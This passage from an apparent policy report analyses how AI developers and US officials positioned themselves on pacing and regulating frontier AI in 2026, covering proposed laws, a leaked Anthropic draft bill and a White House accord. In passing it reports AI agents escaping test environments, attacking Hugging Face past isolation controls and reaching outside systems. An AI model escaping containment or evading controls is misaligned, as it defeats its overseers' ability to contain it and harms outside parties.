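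OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help with work led by the US government. The statement set no date and did not require OpenAI to give anything up.

### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government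 help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

These steps match the problems in the game quite closely. Evaluators make cheating visible, government makes the limit binding, and talks with China deal with the third firm. Anthropic committed only to the first.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law:

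1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Their models must undergo testing and audits.
3. Evaluators must work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.
5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

The proposals would let the government block training or a release, and would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei's reason for compulsion is the same as in the game. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". But he rejects a full stop as impractical and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation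 on safety.

Amodei also described steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. Outside evaluators had started work inside the company, and it would try waiting 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to research better ones.

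### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

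Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity gives everyone a single number to compare, but two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they use tools or carry out long tasks after further training.

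Altman and Brockman follow the logic of the game in their memo, arguing that cautious developers need shared rules so as not to fall behind. But the memo sets no penalty for developers who break the limits, and it does not give the first limit or name anyone to check compliance, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki had gone further in September, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

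Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the least specific commitment. VandeHei and Allen report that he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Neither statement commits a company to a particular limit.

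Amodei, Altman and Brockman all favor restraint but disagree on the rule. Amodei would limit how soon a company can use a new model in research, while Altman and Brockman would limit how capable models may become. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes the difficulty as partly how to pace AI and partly how to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. If two developers each insist on a different law, neither law passes and both keep racing.

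### Meta's case against a common slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the developers' explanation on 15 September. He argued that developers already have a strong reason to make their models safe, because people won't use AI agents that fail to do what they ask. As an example, he said Meta had held back its agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns, adding that "we didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). The delay lasted months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

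The other half of Zuckerberg's argument was legal liability, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. In terms of the game, he thinks customers and courts already impose the penalty. If a careless developer loses 2 in sales and damages, slowing down when a model is unsafe is already the better choice for every developer, and a new law would only add cost. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that a company that finds a problem should stop and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

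The record of 2026 gives this argument real support. If no developer could afford to slow down alone, none would have done so, but several did:

- OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Altman.
- It paused parts of its work on a model called Astra in August, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described as perhaps the first public case of a developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.
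- It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. Altman and Brockman said this had "a real competitive cost".
- Anthropic put off its next model and Meta put off Muse.

Some unilateral restraint is therefore possible, and the payoffs in the first table are too stark for delays of a few weeks or months.

Zuckerberg also wants to preserve what he calls "the right balance of power". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports his claim that Meta devotes a significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. In a common slowdown, somebody would have to set the pace for everyone, which would give them great influence over the industry. People who suspect the largest developers of seeking regulatory capture also fear that kind of influence.

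The argument from customers is weakest when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Hugging Face was not a customer for the agents that attacked it, and the main model in the attack was never for sale. Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only after the harm is done and only up to what the developer has. Amodei fears that a future swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

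*Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) accuses Zuckerberg of addicting teenagers to social media with little thought for the consequences. If that is right, people kept using a product that harmed them, which is a problem for a theory that relies on customers to reject harmful products. But customers may be better judges of agents than of social media, because an agent that ignores instructions is easier to notice than a harmful habit.

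Amodei replied to a different part of the case at a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post. He said that companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value of existing AI, so customers would still have plenty to gain if new models came more slowly.

### Restraint on whose terms?

A developer can sincerely want restraint and still want the version that hurts it least. One can judge any developer by what it has already given up, how its preferred terms would affect its own position, and whether it would let someone else enforce them.

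| Developer | What it has given up alone | How its preferred terms could suit it | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least six weeks on its next model | Everyone slows down while it has a commercial lead | Government, by law |
| OpenAI | Several pauses after security problems | Rivals adopt a measure that OpenAI chose | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind | No delay attached to Hassabis's endorsement | A general principle leaves it free to choose the details | Governments, through a pact |
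| Meta | Months on Muse | No common limit while it tries to catch up | Customers and courts |

Anthropic has offered the most detail and the strongest enforcement. But Amodei promised in his September essay that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he argues in his November essay that a company can best pull others toward safer practices if it is ahead of them. Anthropic therefore has both a principled and a commercial reason to prefer rules that keep it ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to lead on safety in this way also makes everyone race harder to build superintelligence.

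Sceptics had questioned Anthropic's motive earlier in the year. Scientific American pointed out that the company's call for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Amodei's view on when to pause has also changed with the company's position. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023, when Anthropic trailed OpenAI, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. That is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect a lead would have changed its mind at the same time.

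The 14-day wait is better evidence of what Anthropic wants. It is about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would accept if the law applied to everyone. A firm that wanted restraint but feared falling behind would do a little alone and offer to do more if its rivals had to, as Anthropic has. So would a firm that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much. A six-week delay is a larger sacrifice, since American developers are, according to Amodei, "rarely more than a few months apart". Outsiders can't yet tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway to get the model ready, though the embedded evaluators might be able to.

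The same doubt applies to OpenAI, whose pauses mostly followed its own security failures. A company has to stop and repair a leak whether or not it believes in pacing. OpenAI also faces commercial pressure not to pause. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a memo from Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal before it sells shares in 2027, and that its sales growth had reportedly stalled. Discounting makes money earned soon count for more than money earned later, so a delay lowers the number that OpenAI's managers are trying to raise. A shared slowdown would lower it too, but would at least stop rivals from taking OpenAI's customers.

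Meta's interests are just as clear. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) describes Zuckerberg as trying to keep anyone from stopping Meta as it catches up with its competitors. Meta would lose from a limit that held every company in its present place and gain from one that applied only to the leaders. Nvidia gains from a faster race because it sells chips to developers. As with Yandle's bootleggers, profiting from a position doesn't make it wrong, and that applies to Zuckerberg and Huang as much as to Amodei.

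Each company could support its argument by accepting the part that would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic could back a limit that applied first to whoever had the strongest model. OpenAI could accept a measure of capability that outsiders chose, with a named enforcer and a penalty. Google DeepMind could state a limit it would obey. Meta could support strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its models cause even if it took reasonable care, since Zuckerberg relies on the courts to do what Amodei would ask regulators to do.

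## What AI developers have done when a specific rule was proposed

General calls for regulation leave out much of what a law has to settle, such as who can stop a model and how much evidence they need. A company's response to a specific proposal is a better guide to what it would accept, especially if the proposal would have changed something the company was already doing. A company that endorses a rule it already follows gives up only the freedom to stop following it later.

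### The record in 2024 and 2025

The table covers six developers and five proposals. The last proposal is a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. A dash means the company has no clear public position of its own.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | Ten-year freeze (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
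| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed | Criticised, then welcomed | Signed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for another way to comply | Welcomed once signed | Signed | Had sought relief from state rules |
| Google | Opposed | — | — | Signed | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | — | Refused | Lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | — | — | — | Signed | Lobbied for it |
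| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | — | — | Signed the safety chapter only | — |

In July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It objected to creating a new state agency and to letting the attorney general sue a developer before its model had harmed anyone. The legislature removed the agency from the bill and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. In 2026 the company asked Congress to let officials act before a disaster, a power it had argued against in 2024. Models improved a great deal in between, which could explain the change.

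Anthropic gave up less when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described it as the first large AI company to back the bill. In its announcement, Anthropic pointed out that it already published its safety policy and reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. It argued that without a law, developers would face growing incentives to cut back on these practices. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic repeated that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew.

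This is shared restraint on a small scale, in which each company keeps doing something slightly burdensome because its rivals have to do it too. Seat maximisation and raising rivals' costs also fit, because the rule required almost nothing new of Anthropic and more of any competitor with weaker practices. At the time that meant mainly xAI, which had missed its own May 2025 deadline for a safety policy and finished one only in August.

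New York's RAISE Act was received less warmly. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, objected that its definition of a safety incident was too broad and that 72 hours was too little time to report one. He also feared that smaller companies would face multi-million dollar fines for technical violations, and preferred a single national rule. Governor Kathy Hochul made the bill more like SB 53 before signing it, but the 72-hour limit stayed. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final law.

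OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it wanted the federal government to handle the risks the bill covered. In August 2025 it asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU Code, or an agreement with federal testers, as already complying with SB 53. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes OpenAI's warning that legislators might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 California environmental law that opponents of new housing use to delay projects in court. Ten months later OpenAI named SB 53 as a foundation for federal law. By then SB 53 had turned out to cost little to follow and had become the mildest of the plausible national standards.

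Meta argued that SB 1047 would make it risky to release models that anyone can download, because the developer could be liable for what others did with them. SB 53 did not include that liability, and Meta, which had published its own safety framework in February 2025, called the bill a positive step. Google and Microsoft were less visible in 2025, although the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, lobbied against SB 53.

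Musk's support for SB 1047 is the hardest position to explain by self-interest, because xAI had no published safety policy and the bill would have changed its conduct the most. But xAI was a year-old company competing with much stronger rivals, and a law that slowed them might have helped it. Musk had also warned about AI for a decade, so his support could have come from conviction or self-interest. In Europe, xAI accepted the Code's chapter on safety but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright. It later sued to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. xAI seems to object less to safety duties than to disclosing its training data.

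The EU Code is voluntary, but companies were under pressure to sign it. The AI Act binds them whether they sign or not. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, the European Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and has promised them "increased trust". A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show in another way that it complies. The theory of outside pressure fits this case well, since four of the six companies signed in full once refusing could no longer exempt them from the rules.

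Anthropic differed most clearly from the other companies over the freeze on state laws, which would have left all six with fewer rules to follow. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to pass it, while Amodei argued in a newspaper essay for federal transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. Opposing the freeze made sense for a developer that wanted its competitors bound, for whatever reason, but not for one that cared only about its own compliance costs.

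### Why the stronger clauses disappeared

CSIS's finding that successful state bills mirrored industry practice has two possible explanations. Developers may have blocked any requirement that would have burdened them, or legislators may have copied practices that companies had already shown to be workable.

The history of outside evaluation supports the first. CSIS reports that New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but that the clause met "fierce opposition" and was missing from the signed text. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it from the final version. Legislators in both states wanted the rule before they gave it up.

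Illinois then required outside evaluation, and OpenAI came to accept it. By 2026 the company listed independent audits among three things that every state law should require, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). In Massachusetts, OpenAI objected to the Senate's AI provisions and suggested a requirement like Illinois's. Anthropic supported the Senate's version, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

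The audits OpenAI accepts are fairly undemanding. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyzes the company's federal proposal of the same name, points out that the auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, but would not judge whether its public report was complete or withheld too much. A company with a weak framework could pass every year by following it.

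Anthropic has asked for stronger rules over time. CSIS ranked the transparency proposal that the company offered legislators in 2025 among the lightest of nine frameworks. It was the only one without measures to protect models from theft, which CSIS found surprising. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal included outside testing and a compulsory security programme.

### Five plans for a federal law

The bill that became the FRONTIER Act began in early June 2026 as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft proposed a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop models, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI described the draft as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted serious new duties for developers and Trahan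 accepted broad preemption.

Many in the industry had favoured preemption for years, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted. The article also quoted Chip Roy, a conservative congressman, calling it a "non-starter". The draft would have overridden laws including the one on training data that xAI was fighting in court.

The developers' own proposals show what they would give in exchange. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies, and Khan's analysis adds details for OpenAI:

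| Developer | Who could stop a model | Outside checks | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A federal agency | Independent evaluators, with safeguards such as random assignment | Stays unless Congress passes something at least as strict |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Nobody; a federal body must test a model but cannot block it | Yearly audit | Congress copies the state laws, then overrides them |
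| Google | Nobody; developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly audit, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A regulator that licenses models | Testing as part of licensing | Criticises the present patchwork |
| Meta | Nobody; the government gets access to partly trained models | None mentioned | No position on preemption |

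Among the proposals from 2026, only Anthropic's would give the government anything comparable to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Microsoft's blueprint went further, but it dates from 2023, when Altman was also asking for licensing. Meta opposes any review before release. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

OpenAI's plan would make federal testing compulsory, which makes it sound stricter than it is. Khan notes that a developer could release its model anyway if the testers missed a deadline. If six models arrived and the agency could finish only four evaluations in time, two could go on sale untested, and the other four could go on sale even if they tested badly.

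Khan worries mainly that Congress could override state laws on the day it passed a statute, while the tests meant to replace them would take years to develop. Nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or how fast AI is improving itself. In the meantime, companies would have the benefit of preemption without the federal duties that justified it. Philip Morris also cared most about keeping the states out, which supports the theory that incumbents back a rule for the advantage it brings. But OpenAI's plan leaves developers liable for severe harms, with no general exemption, which a company concerned only with its own protection would be unlikely to offer.

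### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic also has a public framework, dated 10 June, so readers can compare more directly than usual what a developer advocates in public and what it asks legislators to enact.

| | Published framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | A government agency, which can block or reverse a release | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
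| What officials must show | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | An imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as grounds for blocking |
| Who evaluates | Qualified independent evaluators | Evaluators that register with the department and certify themselves |
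| State law | Existing rules stay unless Congress matches or exceeds the framework | Federal law overrides the California, New York and Illinois laws |

Quartz summarised the framework when it appeared, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described the draft's main terms. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the evaluators stayed independent.

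The high threshold drew much of the mockery, but Anthropic took the figures from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones. The draft's biggest difference from other laws is that a model would stay in use until a judge ruled, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the hearing would come after the suspension.

Suppose the ruling takes two weeks, and the model earns $2 billion a year. Suspending the model until the ruling would cost the developer about $77 million. If the model might cause $1 billion in damage during those two weeks, suspending it is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above about 8%. If it might cause $100 billion in damage, the chance need only be above about 0.08%. The case for suspending the model therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be.

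*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes other obstacles to blocking a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. In the example, the judge would have to weigh the $77 million but would not be told to weigh the $1 billion, although the department would presumably raise it.

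The evaluators would not be much of a safeguard either, because the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, set no standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Gomez's comparison with the rating agencies fits the draft better than it fits the FRONTIER Act.

Only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules later, because the draft never let the department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. On preemption, the draft resembled the July text of the FRONTIER Act but also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this probably made it even harder to get a court order. Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

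### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic defended its leaked draft AI bill before disowning parts of it. A spokesperson told reporters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as being on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the text.

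Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, gave the fullest reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out ideas too new to put into law, such as pacing. He said the new version would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, but that some members of Congress would not pass any law that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained.

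Cimino defended the role of the court, arguing that the power to stop a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, as it does with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. But Cimino agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. Officials would also depend on an evaluator that the developer had picked.

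Amodei spoke about the draft on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he had not read it and said the team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document. The preemption language was too broad, but Anthropic's position had not changed. He promised to lobby in person in the coming months.

These accounts don't fit together well. In October the company called the draft a statement of its framework, but in December its chief executive called it an overreach by staff. Careless drafting could explain an overly broad preemption clause, but it is a poor explanation for the court procedure, which Cimino defended on its merits.

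The dates suggest a better explanation. Anthropic published its framework two days before the June export order. After the order, the company wrote that officials should block a model only through a fair and transparent process. The order had given it a strong reason to want judicial oversight of the Commerce Department's decisions. TechSpot reports that the draft would have stopped any other federal body from suspending a model. Cimino said that export controls would remain, so the government may still have been able to restrict foreign users.

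Outside pressure therefore led Anthropic to want a weaker law. Seat maximisation is also consistent with the draft, which protected the company's freedom to release models. The FRONTIER Act already had Republican sponsors and stronger terms, which weakens Cimino's explanation that Republicans needed something in return. The draft is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply wants rules that bind everyone, but it does not refute it, because Amodei's November essay, published after the backlash, again asked for government power to block models and training. The next text that Anthropic gives to Congress will show whether it wants that power or the weaker terms of the draft.

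### The White House Accord

Companies have been more willing to agree to rules that nobody can enforce. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft was not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

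1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and hears from the internal and external auditors.

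The Accord creates no legal duties, so no agency can fine a company for ignoring it or stop a model that fails an audit. It also doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

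Companies agree most readily to what they already do or can later stop doing. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the Accord's practices. OpenAI, for example, had controls meant to isolate its models before the attack on Hugging Face, though the agents got past them. The Accord probably requires the most change from Meta, whose main policy statement did not mention outside audits. Meta accepted an auditor, but in a document without penalties, which fits CSIS's finding about state laws.

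The administration has since added dates. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check. Still, the auditor deadline is specific enough for outsiders to check in January whether each company has met it.

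The Accord followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached systems outside their tests. It fits the theory of shocks, because those incidents made some response hard to avoid. Outside pressure better explains why the response was a voluntary agreement, since that could weaken the case for a statute. Shared restraint explains little, because the Accord did not ask companies to give up a lead that a rival could gain by ignoring it. The nuclear operators' institute also began without legal powers, but it had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator.

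### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23% more than in the previous three months and 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. In the earlier example, a 75-day delay would cost a leading developer $410 million, more than ten times that total, so the lobbying would pay for itself even with only a modest chance of preventing one such delay.

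These totals don't show what the companies asked for. At least 99 bills in the current Congress concern AI, and the three companies disagree about many of them. Spending rose in the same months as public criticism and the number of serious proposals, as one would expect whether a company was trying to stop a law or write it.

Campaign money is more revealing because donors choose sides. The largest sums that had become public by early 2026 were:

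| Recipient | Main donors | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Anna Brockman; others | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own account | Elect candidates who favour light national rules |
| Meta's own political groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $65 million budget | Elect state candidates friendly to the AI industry |
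| MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | Greg and Anna Brockman, among many others | $25 million from the Brockmans | Support Trump and his allies |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Elect candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Later donations probably raised these totals before the November elections, but the two groups opposed to strict regulation started with more than nine times what Anthropic gave to the other side. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated only slightly when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

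Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped fund the group, but he gave as an individual, so the donation isn't company policy. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after the group began attacking Bores. But legislators considering a similar bill would notice the attack more than OpenAI's welcome. A company loses little by accepting one mild law if its allies make other politicians afraid to propose a stricter one.

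Anthropic's donation also fits more than one explanation. The company said it wanted to support politicians who favoured transparency and opposed overriding state laws without a stronger federal standard. Such rules would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, as shared restraint predicts, but they might also burden competitors more. The leaked draft fits neither explanation well. In February Anthropic paid to help elect opponents of preemption under a weak federal standard, but by the autumn it was offering Congress a preemption clause that its chief executive now calls too broad.

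The spending against regulation does not seem to have worked in November. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Many of the losing candidates may have lost simply because they were in the wrong party in a Democratic year, but the next legislator whom Leading the Future threatens has less reason to back down.

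## How far evidence from elections and older industries applies to AI developers

A governing party that benefits from an electoral law also decides whether to keep it. AI developers that benefit from existing rules have no votes in Congress, so they pay for lobbyists and campaigns.

A developer's consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding oversight. The EU's AI Act applies to Meta even though Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American developers asked for a slower pace and more oversight, but no federal law followed.

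### Who is the reluctant incumbent?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. The Treasury and the White House science office began planning one. Officials circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In August, David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives called President Trump to object, and the work stopped. This account comes from a *WIRED* report, as retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026).

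Zuckerberg's role in this is uncertain. Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg asked only for appointees who shared the president's preference for light regulation, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cites Business Insider. The plan was also mild. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run the regulator under either of the two models officials were considering.

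Some of the reluctance therefore came from companies that benefit from the present rules, as we would expect from the electoral cases. But the administration also has an advantage to protect. Trump has written that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and the June order against Anthropic showed that it can act without meeting any test written for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could require the Commerce Secretary to hold a hearing and justify stopping its model there. The executive branch may therefore be an incumbent too, since a new rule could limit its power and the president can veto it. This is an inference, because Trump has not given it as a reason.

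The government's refusal also makes the executives' requests harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a 75-day delay cost a leading developer about $410 million. If its public support raises the chance of such a law from 3% to 5%, the expected cost is about $8 million, which it might recover in goodwill. If Congress is closely divided and the same support raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the expected cost is $82 million. A request is therefore better evidence of what a company wants when the law has a real chance of passing. New Zealand's two large parties promised a referendum when they probably expected voters to keep the old system, but voters replaced it, which hurt both parties.

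### The reasons Washington gives

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson mainly cite competition with China. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that both accept that AI needs some guardrails, but Trump gave no details and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Johnson said that companies could slow down on their own and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

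This argument is stronger against some rules than others. In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If every day of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed were a day lost to China, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, while a nine-month lead would outlast four 60-day waits. The real loss would be smaller, because developers could do other research during the wait. An audit or a published risk assessment need not delay anything, so the argument hardly applies to most of the FRONTIER Act, which does not include a moratorium.

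The cost to small firms is a weaker reason. Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound in general, but the bills before Congress largely address it. The Washington Examiner reported that even the June draft of the FRONTIER Act put its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. By mid-September, the White House had still not decided whether to support independent auditors, because supporters of faster development feared that the largest companies would capture the auditors.

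Some politicians in both parties distrust the companies themselves. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, as saying it is hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, said nobody should trust billionaires to keep the public safe. Officials were also angry that Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told them on 8 October, and one official said "they were hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews.

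Trump expressed his distrust by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Philip Morris and DuPont both asked for regulation, but neither expected it to be ruinous, so the history partly supports him. Sacks suggested that developers' motive is to avoid the huge product-liability claims they could face if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. That would explain why a company slows down, but not why it wants a law that slows its competitors too. Distrust is also an odd reason to let companies police themselves, as Johnson proposes, because self-policing requires more trust in them than a law with outside inspectors would.

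### The lawmakers who disagree

Many legislators reject the government's position. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for Congress to act immediately, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disputed Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules.

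Their proposals differ a good deal, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes:

| Sponsors | Proposal |
|---|---|
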